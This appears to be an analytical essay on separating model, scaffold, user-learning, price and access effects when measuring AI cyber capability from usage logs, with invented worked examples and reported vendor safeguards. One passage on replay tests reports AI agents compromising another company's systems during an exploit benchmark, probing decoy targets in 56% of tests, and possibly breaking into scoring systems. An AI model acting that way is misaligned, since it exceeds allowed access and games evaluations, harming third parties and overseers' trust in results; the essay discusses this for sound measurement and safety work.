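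The choice of method can matter as much with real data. Melitz and Polanec studied Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, when labour productivity grew by about 50 log points (a logarithmic measure of percentage growth). Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's method attributed 9.9 of those points to new firms. The newer method attributed −2.3 points to them, because they were less productive than the surviving firms.

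Newcomers produced 27,000 of the company's 36,000 successful sessions in the later month, so a negative figure for entry doesn't mean that they achieved little. The three parts, like the shares in the earlier split, don't identify causes.

### Whether the stayers improved

The stayers' gain of 4 points could come entirely from a shift to easier tasks. At the earlier success rates of 30% on easy tasks and 5% on hard ones, an increase in the share of easy tasks from 84% to 100% would raise the stayers' overall success rate from 26% to 30%.

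Task choice could also explain the other groups' success rates. Leavers would have an 11% success rate if 24% of their tasks were easy, and newcomers would have 22.5% if 70% were. Across all groups, 60% of tasks would then be easy in the first month and 76% in the later one, the same mix as in the earlier example with easier tasks. Every difference between the groups could therefore come from task choice, with no difference in skill and no improvement in the model.

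The stayers may still have learned which jobs the agent handles badly and stopped giving it those. That saves them time, but it doesn't raise their success on tasks of a given difficulty. To measure realized capability, the company should split the stayers' gain into rate and mix effects, as it does for all users.

The stayers' rate can also rise because the more successful stayers run a larger share of the sessions. Suppose half of the 6,000 stayers succeed in 20% of their sessions throughout, and the other half in 32%. If both halves run the same number of sessions, the combined rate is 26%. If the more successful half later runs 25,000 of the stayers' 30,000 sessions, the combined rate rises to 30%, even though no account has improved.

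Melitz and Polanec's method can detect this by splitting the stayers' part in two. The first component is the change in the simple average across accounts, which is zero here. The second is the change in how strongly success goes together with a larger share of sessions, which accounts for all 4 points here. This is another reason to publish the simple average along with the combined rate.

Luck can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose every account has a constant 20% chance of success in each session, and users give up if their first four sessions all fail. About 41% of accounts leave. The remaining accounts had a first-month success rate of about 34%, because the comparison leaves out the unlucky ones. In the later month they return to 20%, so they seem to get much worse although their chance of success hasn't changed.

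Not all users quit because they failed early, but people who fail at first in security work are less likely to continue, so luck probably raises the first-month success rate of those who stay. The company can check the months in between. If the stayers' success rate falls immediately after the first month and then levels off, early luck is a likely explanation. Any real improvement in the same period could be larger than the stayers' figures suggest.

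### Bans, returning users and shared accounts

Some users leave a cyber cohort because the company bans them, and these may be the users who matter most. Suppose 500 accounts carry out attacks on real targets in the first month. The company then bans 200 of them, whose sessions had succeeded 40% of the time. The other 300 still succeed 20% of the time, as before. The cohort's average success rate falls from 28% to 20%, although nobody became less able.

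If all 200 banned users return under new accounts and work as before, the true success rate across the 500 people is still 28%, but in the company's records old accounts succeed 20% of the time and new ones 40%. An analyst might conclude that beginners had become twice as good as experienced attackers, perhaps because of a better model. Comparing the remaining 300 accounts with their own earlier results would correctly show no change, but would leave out the most successful attackers.

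The same bans would hardly be visible in the count of all cyber work. The 200 accounts are 2% of the first month's 10,000 and contribute only about −0.3 points to the exit effect. The company should therefore study suspected attackers separately instead of relying on the overall split.

Bans can also depend on whether an attack succeeds. A company is probably more likely to notice a successful attack, because the victim may report it. Failed attackers then make up a larger share of the remaining accounts, and faster detection would make this group look less capable over time. To limit the problem, the company should keep banned accounts in the cohort, as in its session counts, and show their results separately from those of people who left by choice.

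The company can also try to recognise returning users through payment details, devices or distinctive prompts. A match can be wrong, since two colleagues may share an office network and a company card. The safest approach is to calculate the cohort's results with and without the suspected matches. If users who seem new but match a banned account succeed far more often than other newcomers, the company should not treat their results as evidence about beginners.

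Ordinary customers with several accounts cause a milder version of this error. For this reason, Chatterji and colleagues expect their count of ChatGPT accounts to be somewhat higher than the number of people. But most people who open a second account have no reason to hide the first, so the company may find their accounts easier to link.

Teams that share one account cause the opposite problem. An account with 750 sessions might belong to one expert or to ten people with 75 sessions each. If an expert leaves and a trainee takes over the account, the company sees a long-standing user whose success rate drops. If the team later gives each person a separate login, ten people with months of experience look like beginners.

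For business customers, the company can build cohorts of organisations instead of accounts. A security firm that adds logins then keeps its original starting date, so its staff don't appear as new users. The firm's success rate can still change when it hires better testers, so this method measures what the firm achieves with the agent, not how much each person has learned.

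## Allowing for changes of model

The invented company's 6,000 stayers raised their success rate from 26% to 30%. Suppose experts have checked that these users didn't move to easier tasks. The rise may have come from a better model, from users learning to work with the agent, or from the company improving the scaffold around the model. To separate these explanations, the company needs to know who used which model, and when.

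### Looking for a jump at release

The simplest test is to plot success by day and mark model release dates. A jump on a release date suggests that the new model caused it, because thousands of users rarely become more skilled overnight.

In its autonomy study, Anthropic applied the same reasoning to the longest Claude Code turns, which nearly doubled in length between October and January. The growth was smooth across model releases, but Anthropic would have expected a sharp jump at each launch if autonomy depended purely on capability. It concluded that other causes probably contributed, such as users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

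That conclusion is modest and probably right, but the smooth curve is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Suppose an old model succeeds in 20% of sessions and a new one in 30%, and a tenth of all sessions move to the new model each week. Overall success then rises by one point a week for ten weeks, with no jump in the chart, even though the new model caused the whole rise. If the company releases another model every few months, these gradual rises can merge into one steady climb. Anthropic's chart also uses a seven-day rolling average, which spreads a one-day jump over a week, but this can't explain a rise that lasted three months.

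Success can also rise gradually because users are slow to learn what a new model can do. They may select it on its first day but keep giving it the jobs they gave the old one. If they take two months to discover that it can write exploits, success on exploits will rise over those two months. That rise requires both the new model and the learning, so attributing it to only one of them would be a mistake.

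Two details support Anthropic's reading. The longest turns probably come from heavy users, who tend to switch to new models early, so a release should affect this measure faster than it affects an average. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this estimate isn't directly comparable to turn length, but it is at least consistent with existing models being able to handle longer jobs than users were giving them.

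Turn length is also a poor measure for a release test, because a better model can shorten it. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes. The AI newsletter Latent Space interprets the last part of Anthropic's chart as a rebound that came with the release of Opus 4.6. If so, releases may matter more than the smooth stretch suggests. But the number of users doubled during the dip before the rebound, and a change in who was using the product could have caused both the dip and the rebound.

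A more informative chart lines up accounts by the day each one switched models, rather than by calendar date. In the example with 20% and 30%, success would jump by ten percentage points on the day of the switch, even though the company's overall curve is smooth. If users needed time to learn what the new model could do, success would start to climb after the switch.

### Comparing users who switched with users who have not

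People who switch to a new model in its first weeks are rarely typical. They follow the news, have harder problems and often build their own tools. In these invented figures for the stayers, the early switchers were already more successful before the new model came out:

| Stayers | Accounts | Success in first month | Success in later month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the new model | 2,000 | 34% | 42% | +8 |
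| Still on the old model | 4,000 | 22% | 24% | +2 |
| All stayers | 6,000 | 26% | 30% | +4 |

An analyst who looked only at the later month would find that users of the new model were 18 points ahead. They had been 12 points ahead before they switched. Comparing the switchers with their own earlier results gives 8 points, but users who kept the old model also gained 2, perhaps from a scaffold update that reached everyone. The method called *difference-in-differences* subtracts the second change from the first:

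effect of switching = (42 − 34) − (24 − 22) = 6 points

Since only a third of the stayers switched, the new model accounts for about 2 of the 4 points that stayers gained overall.

This result depends on the assumption that without the new model, the switchers would also have gained 2 points. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the company can check whether the two groups changed at the same rate in earlier months. If the switchers had already been gaining 3 points more than the others over similar periods, 3 of the 6 points probably come from that older trend.

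The assumption also depends on how the analyst measures the change. The users who kept the old model went from 22% to 24%, a relative rise of 9%. If the switchers had also risen by 9% without the new model, they would have reached about 37%, and the effect of the new model would be 5 points instead of 6. The company should publish the results for both groups so that readers can make either calculation.

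The timing of the switch can also distort the result. Some users change models after a run of failures. Their success rate would have recovered anyway, so the method would overstate the new model's effect. Other users hear that a release is coming and save their hardest jobs for it. This makes their earlier results look better and their later ones worse, so the method would understate the effect. The company can leave out the last few weeks before each switch and calculate the change separately for easy and hard tasks.

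The method also assumes that one group's switch to the new model doesn't affect the other group. In a security team, a colleague with the new model may write a test program that everybody then uses. Users of the old model then improve too, so the subtraction removes part of the new model's effect. For business customers, the company can avoid some of this by comparing whole organisations.

When users switch in different months, the comparison group must include only accounts that haven't switched yet. Suppose people who switched in January are still learning and gain 2 points a month. Using them as the comparison for people who switch in March would subtract those 2 points from the March switchers' gain. Fewer accounts remain on the old model over time, and the last ones may be forgotten automated systems, so the comparison should stop before only those are left.

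A random rollout would avoid most of these problems. The company could make the new model the default for a randomly chosen half of its accounts a month before the rest. It should compare everyone in the two halves, including people who changed the setting back, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection. If success is 3 points higher in the half that got the new default early, and the default changed the model for 60% of the accounts in that half, the effect on those accounts is about 5 points.

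### Recording the model that answered

All these comparisons require the company to know which model did the work. The *selected model* is the one the user chose, and the *served model* is the one that answered. They are usually the same, but they often differ for cyber work because companies send suspicious requests to weaker models.

OpenAI began rerouting some requests to another model when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported the launch on 5 February, with automated monitoring among the safeguards. According to OpenAI, classifiers detected signals of suspicious cyber activity and routed high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber work. A user could therefore select GPT-5.3-Codex, ask for an exploit and get a response from GPT-5.2.

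OpenAI expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic, but cyber work can also be a very small portion, so rerouting could still affect much of it. In the invented company's first classifier example, only 1% of sessions were cyber. If the company rerouted 0.5% of all its sessions, and all of those were cyber, half of its cyber sessions would go to the weaker model.

Suppose the new model succeeds in 40% of cyber sessions and the weaker one in 20%, on tasks of the same difficulty. If the company reroutes 10% of the new model's sessions to the weaker one, the success rate listed under the new model's name is 38%. If it then makes its classifier stricter and reroutes 50%, the listed rate falls to 30%. An analyst whose data showed only which model was selected would think the new model had got worse.

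Sorting sessions by served model removes this error but creates another, because the classifier leaves the new model with work that looks harmless, such as patching, and sends the exploits to the weaker one. A comparison by served model then partly compares easy tasks with hard ones. The company should record both the selected and the served model for each session. Sorting by selected model shows what users got after they chose the new model, including the effect of the safeguards. To compare the models themselves, the analyst needs the served model and tasks of the same difficulty.

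Some of Anthropic's models differ only in their safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, the general release, and Claude Mythos 5, available to a small group, share an underlying model. Fable 5 routes certain cyber requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, confirms that the two have identical *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training.

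With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on a test based on the Firefox browser. Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5.1. Fable's classifiers fired consistently on all the cyber capability tests, so its scores would be nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. Usage records that group Fable and Mythos together because they share weights would therefore combine models with very different cyber capabilities in practice.

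One session can also contain work by both models. Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for flaws, but requests to build exploits fall back to Opus 4.8. A session on the image library might begin with Fable 5.1 finding a flaw and end with Opus 4.8 trying to exploit it. The company has to record which model served each turn, because a single label for the session would be wrong for some of them.

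*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) advises Anthropic's customers to base their statistics on the model that answered, because statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. A marker in the response shows where the model changes, but later turns can go straight to Opus 4.8 without a marker. If a conversation falls back on its second turn and continues for eight more, counting markers would find one fallback turn instead of nine. The usage record attached to each response lists the models correctly.

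Helper agents complicate the records further. According to Bricken and colleagues, when a classifier blocks one agent in a session, only that agent moves to Opus 4.8, while the others continue on Fable 5. A block can also come in the middle of a response, in which case Opus 4.8 continues from the partial text and the response contains output from both models.

The selected model can be misleading even when the company stores it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a fallback in its apps, the model menu stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation. If the company logged the menu setting at every turn, it would record Opus 4.8 as the user's choice, even though the fallback selected it. The checks that trigger a fallback also cover files and search results that the model reads, so a fallback doesn't prove that the user asked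 for anything risky.

The same user can get different treatment in different products. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says automatic switching is on by default in its apps, including Claude Code, but off in the API. Without switching, the API returns a refusal with the status code that normally means a request succeeded. A customer who counted those codes would therefore record the refusal as an answered request.

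OpenAI has handled later models differently. For GPT-5.6, it runs an additional check and may give the user the option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable version. Because the user makes the switch, the selected and served models match. But moving to Luna to avoid a delay isn't an ordinary choice between models, so a difference-in-differences calculation should treat these cases separately. If an account has made many potentially risky requests, the checks may temporarily apply to everything it does on the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including work unrelated to security.

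Even the served model's name may not be enough to allow for changes of model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that OpenAI trained this adjustable refusal boundary into the model itself. Two accounts with "GPT-6 Astra" in every record may therefore get different amounts of help with the same task. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that a general model name in the API can also stand for different versions, depending on which access OpenAI has approved for the customer.

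The invented company would need these fields for each turn:

| Field | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|
| Model the user first selected | Treating an automatic switch as the user's choice |
| Exact version that answered | Crediting a new model with an older model's work |
| Reason for any switch | Mixing blocked requests with voluntary changes |
| Safeguard setting | Mistaking extra refusals for lower ability |
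| Scaffold version | Crediting the model with improvements in its tools |

### Replaying the same tasks

Companies often update the scaffold and the model at about the same time. Anthropic says Claude Code improves daily. If every user gets both updates in the same week, no one can separate their effects, even with perfect records.

In a *replay test*, the company reconstructs a fixed set of tasks from past cyber sessions and runs them with old and new models and scaffolds. For the image library, it would restore the version of the code the user had, the malformed file and the first request. A separate program would check whether the agent had reproduced the crash. Because the users and tasks stay the same in every run, neither can explain a difference in the results.

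OpenAI uses a related method to predict how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's response and has the new model write another. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and its predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explains how OpenAI checks the predictions by repeating the same measurements on real traffic after release.

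This method needs changes before it can measure success at cyber work. OpenAI mostly replays a single response, while reproducing a flaw can take an agent hundreds of steps. For coding agents, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools, because connecting an old conversation to live systems is difficult and could be dangerous. An imitation is good enough for studying behaviour, but its output might include a crash that would never happen in the real program, so the invented company should run the real image library on an isolated machine.

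The isolation must be strict. During one run of the exploit-writing test ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems. OpenAI later put decoy targets around the hardest tasks from that test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never did. If an old model gets some answers by breaking into the scoring system and a new one solves the tasks as intended, a replay test will understate the improvement. The company should keep the scoring program out of the agent's reach and review the transcripts of successful runs.

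A new model's training data may also contain the answers. Mythos 5.1's runs to June 2026, so it could include a public write-up of a flaw that a user found in April. OpenAI had similar concerns about a public exploit benchmark, so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Mythos 5.1's developer can likewise compare results on flaws published before and after the model's training data ends.

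Before comparing models, the company should replay the old model with the old scaffold and check that the results match its records. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.4 and found the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour agreed roughly within the margin of error. A large difference would suggest that the reconstruction is missing something, such as a file or corrections that users typed during the original session. If real users often corrected the agent, success in the replay will be lower than in the records. The company can still use the replay to compare models, but not to predict customers' success rates.

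Old tasks also reflect what users thought the old model could do. OpenAI lists this among the main limits of its method, since users adapt their requests to each new model. The company should therefore build a second set of tasks from sessions after the release. If the new model's advantage is much larger on the second set, part of its value comes from jobs that users had not tried before.

### How much comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

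Suppose the company replays its tasks with all four combinations and gets these invented success rates:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 18% |
| New model | 20% | 40% |

The new model alone adds 10 points, and the new scaffold alone adds 8. If the two effects added up, success with both would be 28%. It is 40%, so combining them adds a further 12 points, called the *interaction*. It might arise because the new scaffold includes a debugger and a notes file, and the old model seldom makes good use of either.

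The order of the two releases would decide how the change looked to customers. If the company released the model first, users would see a gain of 10 points from the model and then 20 from the scaffold. In the other order, they would see 8 from the scaffold and then 22 from the model. Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley shares:

model = (10 + 22) ÷ 2 = 16 points

scaffold = (8 + 20) ÷ 2 = 14 points

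These add up to the full 30 points, with the interaction split equally between them. The company should also publish all four success rates, because the shares alone don't show how much the two improvements depend on each other.

The size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. The new model doubles success with the old scaffold, and the new scaffold multiplies the old model's success by 1.8. Multiplying these effects would give 3.6 times the original 10%, or 36%, so most of the interaction disappears when it is measured in ratios.

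An interaction is also hard to estimate precisely because it combines the errors of four success rates. With 500 separate tasks per combination, the 95% interval would be about 12 ± 7 points. With 100, it would be about 12 ± 16, which includes zero. Running the same tasks in all four combinations usually narrows these intervals.

Published results show that a scaffold (also called a harness) can matter as much as a new model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results for the same models in different scaffolds. On a small coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another. GPT-5, at a medium reasoning setting, solved 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 percentage points, so on that measure the effect of changing the scaffold was the same for both.

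*When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. A security team whose tools suit an older model could therefore get worse results after switching to a newer one.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, gives more weight to models. Within one scaffold, success on a coding benchmark rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. The survey reports that results for "Claude Opus 4/4.5" varied only from 73.2% to 77.6% between scaffolds. But the 73.2% is for Opus 4, while another figure in that range, 76.8%, is for Opus 4.5. The comparison mixes a change of scaffold with a change of model, which is the mistake a replay test is meant to prevent.

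*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives a very small estimate of how much scaffolds matter. Across 642 tasks, the choice of task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These percentages make the effects look smaller than they are, because most of the variation between individual runs comes from the tasks and from chance. In the invented replay test, success rises from 10% to 40%, yet the model and scaffold together explain only about 7% of the variance. If two equally common scaffolds had an average success rate near 50%, a share of 0.3% would correspond to a gap of about 5 percentage points between them.

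The scaffold's share also depends on how a share is defined. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, counts the entire interaction as part of the harness's share. With random variation between runs left out, this definition would give the invented company's scaffold 48% of the variation in success. Counting the interaction as part of the model's share instead would reduce the scaffold's share to 40%.

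A scaffold can also change what users achieve without changing the success rate much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that the model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 1.3 million with another. A user who pays by the token could make roughly twice as many attempts with the second scaffold for the same money.

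## Allowing for changes of price, limits, products and access

Cheaper attempts can increase the number of sessions even if the model, the scaffold and the users stay the same. A higher usage limit, free credits, a new product or looser safeguards for approved users can do the same. If several of these changes happened between the invented company's two months, they could explain much of the growth from 40,000 to 150,000 cyber sessions.

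### Keeping a dated list of events

The company can list every event that is likely to change usage on its own, then mark these events on all its charts, including those for accounts, sessions per account and success. It can use a vertical line for a permanent change and a shaded band for a temporary one. The table shows part of such a list for an analyst at OpenAI. The entries on OpenAI come from four of its posts: *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

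| Date in 2026 | Event | Likely effect on OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Trusted Access for Cyber begins, along with $10 million in API credits | Fewer refusals for approved users, and free attempts for some |
| 14 April | OpenAI announces an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | More accounts with fewer refusals |
| 10 August | OpenAI introduces two new access tiers and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users can hand over work that earlier models refused |
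| 1 September | Individual accounts in the programme must use hardware security keys | Some accounts may lapse, and shared ones may split up |
| 3 September | OpenAI commits $1 billion in subsidised access | A rise that may reverse when the credits run out |
| September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 at a lower price per token | Some customers may move to Anthropic |

For each event, the company should record the date it took effect, which can be later than the announcement. For example, OpenAI announced the hardware-key rule on 10 August, three weeks before it applied. The company should also record any end date. OpenAI wants defenders to use the $1 billion within six months, so their usage could fall in March 2027 even if they find the models as useful as before.

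With a long list of events, an analyst can easily find one to explain any rise in a chart. If the analyst looked two weeks either side of each event, the five OpenAI entries alone would cover nearly 40% of the days from 5 February to 3 September. The company should therefore write down in advance which accounts each event should affect and in which direction. A rise that is just as large among accounts the event should not affect probably has another cause.

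Security competitions also belong on the list. Suppose 1,000 students each run 20 sessions during a weekend contest, adding 20,000 sessions, half the invented company's first-month total. The success rate may also jump because the organisers chose puzzles they knew could be solved. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a military example, the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, in which participants used OpenAI's security models to build and run agents for cyber operations.

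### When a price cut buys more attempts

Suppose users have 10,000 tasks of equal difficulty, and each attempt costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time. They try each task once and solve 1,000. The company then cuts the price to $0.20, and users spend the same dollar on five attempts per task. Sessions rise fivefold to 50,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.41

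The table compares this with a price cut that doesn't change users' behaviour, and with a better model at the old price.

| | Before | Price cut, five attempts | Price cut, one attempt | Better model, old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Success per attempt | 10% | 10% | 10% | 41% |
| Success per task | 10% | 41% | 10% | 41% |
| Tasks solved per $1,000 | 100 | 410 | 500 | 410 |

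If a price cut leads users to make five attempts at a task, success per task and per dollar can match those of a better model, and only success per attempt distinguishes the two cases. If users don't retry after the price cut, only success per dollar changes. The company should therefore report all three measures.

It should also count solved tasks rather than successful sessions. If users attempt every task five times, 5,000 sessions succeed, but users solve only about 4,100 tasks because they solve some more than once. If they stop at the first success, they solve the same number of tasks in about 41,000 sessions.

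One can reasonably call the rise from 10% to 41% a gain in realized capability, because users finish four times as many tasks of the same difficulty, and a criminal who needs one working exploit may not care how many attempts failed. OpenAI said in its April post that sophisticated harnesses were getting stronger capabilities from existing models by using more computation, and that safeguards therefore can't wait for a single future threshold.

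However, the price cut did not make the model or its users more skilled. Anyone willing to spend $5 on a task could already have reached 41%, so the cut only saved well-funded attackers money. Retrying works best when failures are harmless and success is obvious. A crash is easy to recognise, but five code reviews may produce five lists of suspected flaws that somebody has to check. On a live network, every failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

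The rise is best described as a gain in realized capability for people who couldn't afford retries before, and it isn't evidence that the model is more capable.

The 41% figure also depends on the attempts being independent. If the agent always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, five attempts per task still solve only 10% of them. If half the tasks have a 20% chance per attempt and the other half are impossible, five attempts solve 34%. The company can check how often a second attempt succeeds after the first fails. That rate would be 10% if attempts are independent, about 9% in the mixed case, and zero if the agent never solves a task it has failed once. But users tend to retry tasks that nearly worked, so the measured rate would be too high for tasks in general.

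### What an attempt costs

Real price cuts are often smaller than 80%. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 5. The same money buys 25% more tokens, so a user who could afford four attempts can now afford five. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of solving a task rises from 34% to 41%. But the lower price came with a new model, which probably changed both the success rate and the number of tokens per attempt.

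The cost of an attempt can also change while list prices stay the same. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.4 solved 36 of 80 programming tasks for $25.72, or about 71 cents per solved task. Of the 87,000 tokens it used per task, 49,000 were cached input, which is text the system had already processed and is billed at a tenth of the normal input price. Output made up a fifth of the tokens but about four fifths of the cost, so an agent update that shortened answers would make attempts cheaper without an announced price cut.

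The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million and produced exploits for 948 vulnerabilities. That is about $1,270 per exploit if the whole cost went into them. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 vulnerabilities with the same testing system. Neither report gives the cost of the older model's run, so we can't tell from them whether the number of exploits per dollar also rose.

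The price per token is a poor substitute for the cost per solved task. C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber* puts GPT-6 Cyber at $20 and $100 per million tokens, five times the price of Opus 5.5. It would still be cheaper per solved task if it needed less than a fifth as many tokens for each one.

### How strongly usage responds to price

Economists measure this response as *elasticity*:

elasticity = ln(new usage ÷ old usage) ÷ ln(new price ÷ old price)

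In the invented example, usage rises fivefold when the price falls to a fifth, so the elasticity is −1 and total spending stays the same. When the elasticity is between −1 and 0, demand is *inelastic*, and a price cut reduces total spending because usage rises too little to make up for the lower price.

*State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. It found that demand was inelastic overall, though hobbyists and automated developer systems were very sensitive to cost, while businesses paid high prices for important tasks. It also found some evidence of the *Jevons paradox*, in which making something cheaper or more efficient increases total consumption. When some models became very cheap and fast, people used them for far more tasks and consumed more tokens overall.

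The study bases its claim that demand is inelastic partly on the heavy use of expensive models. This is weak evidence of how users respond to a price cut, because expensive models are often better, which can hide the effect of price. The traffic also covers every kind of work, not just security. Security users probably include both banks that will pay for a thorough review and hobbyists scanning for bounties, so a single elasticity may not describe either group well.

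Even a rough estimate of price elasticity helps rule out explanations. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 20% price cut raises usage by about 12%. For the same cut to explain the whole rise from 40,000 to 150,000 sessions, the elasticity would have to be about −6, which is implausible for total demand. A single company could see a large response, though, if its price cut attracted customers from competitors.

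When a new model and a lower price arrive together, the company can estimate the effect of the price by comparing API customers, who pay by the token, with subscribers, who get the new model for the same monthly fee. Suppose cyber sessions rise by 40% among API customers and by 25% among subscribers. Dividing 1.40 by 1.25 gives 1.12, which suggests that the lower price raised API cyber sessions by about 12%. This is a difference-in-differences comparison in ratios, so it needs evidence that cyber sessions grew at similar rates in the two groups before the launch.

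### Usage limits

For subscribers, the usage limit often determines how many attempts they can make. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a subscriber whose limit allows two attempts at a task has a 19% chance of solving it, and one whose limit allows five has a 41% chance.

A few accounts can cause most of the change in use that follows a change in price, limits, products or access. Suppose 500 of the invented company's 10,000 first-month accounts reach a limit of 10 cyber sessions every week. Over four weeks they run 20,000 sessions, half the company's total. If the company doubles the limit and these accounts reach the new one every week, the total rises by 50%, even though no users join and the other 95% of accounts run the same number of sessions as before.

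The company should therefore record which accounts reach the limit and how often. If sessions rise mainly among those accounts after the company raises the limit, the limit had probably been restricting their use. If sessions rise just as much among accounts that never came near the limit, the cause is probably something else.

A token limit can also become more restrictive when the model changes. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol because it reasons for longer. A fixed token allowance would then cover fewer attempts, so the number of sessions could fall even if users wanted to do more.

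### Work that moves from chat to a coding agent

On a chat site, a user has to carry code and error messages back and forth, so one task may spread over several sessions. A coding agent can read the files and run the program itself. Suppose users have 10,000 security tasks in each month, and a task takes five chat sessions or one coding-agent session:

| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
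| Tasks on the chat site | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Tasks in the coding agent | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Chat sessions | 37,500 | 12,500 |
| Coding-agent sessions | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| All sessions | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The total number of sessions halves even though users did the same amount of work. Separate trends for each surface correctly show chat sessions falling by two thirds and coding-agent sessions tripling, but they don't show that the number of tasks stayed the same. To see that, the company also has to estimate the number of sessions per task on each surface and follow accounts that move between them.

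Success rates also need a separate trend for each product, but these trends can mislead when the tasks that move between products aren't typical. Suppose the chat site starts with 6,000 easy tasks with a 30% success rate and 4,000 medium tasks with a 15% success rate, while the coding agent has 4,000 hard tasks with a 5% success rate. All the medium tasks move to the coding agent and still succeed 15% of the time. The success rate rises from 24% to 30% on the chat site and from 5% to 10% in the coding agent, even though users solve as many tasks as before.

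To avoid this error, the company should compare tasks of the same difficulty within each surface. It can also calculate a trend for accounts that used only one surface throughout, although people who never try the new product may differ from those who do.

### Sessions without a person, and people without an account

Some new products start sessions by themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes a tool that can scan code on a schedule, watch for changes and review proposed changes before a team accepts them. An optional "Deep scan" makes several passes over the code, and a company could log those passes as one session or several.

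Suppose a team used to start two sessions a month by hand to check its code, and found one flaw a month. It then turns on daily scans and automatic reviews, which run 90 sessions a month and find three flaws. Sessions have risen 45-fold and findings have tripled, while the share of sessions that find a flaw has fallen from 50% to about 3%. The company should record whether a person, a schedule or a code change started each session, and keep a separate data series for each.

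Other products hide users from a developer's account counts. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* describes a partner programme in which security companies build OpenAI's models into their own services. The partners' customers benefit from the models, but only the partners have direct access. If 200 firms gave up their own accounts and used one partner's service instead, OpenAI would see 200 accounts disappear and one become very busy.

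### How verified access changes refusals

Under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI checks the identity of security professionals and blocks fewer requests from those it approves. It now offers this access through Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Demand for the access had been growing, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

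Approval for more access can immediately change a user's results. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a React exploit that GPT-5.5 withholds by default. With trusted access, the same model writes a vulnerable test server and a working exploit. GPT-5.5 still declines to run the exploit against a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees to. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable.

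The size of the change depends on the request and the level of access. In August OpenAI published the share of advanced security requests, such as building chains of exploits, that each model completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

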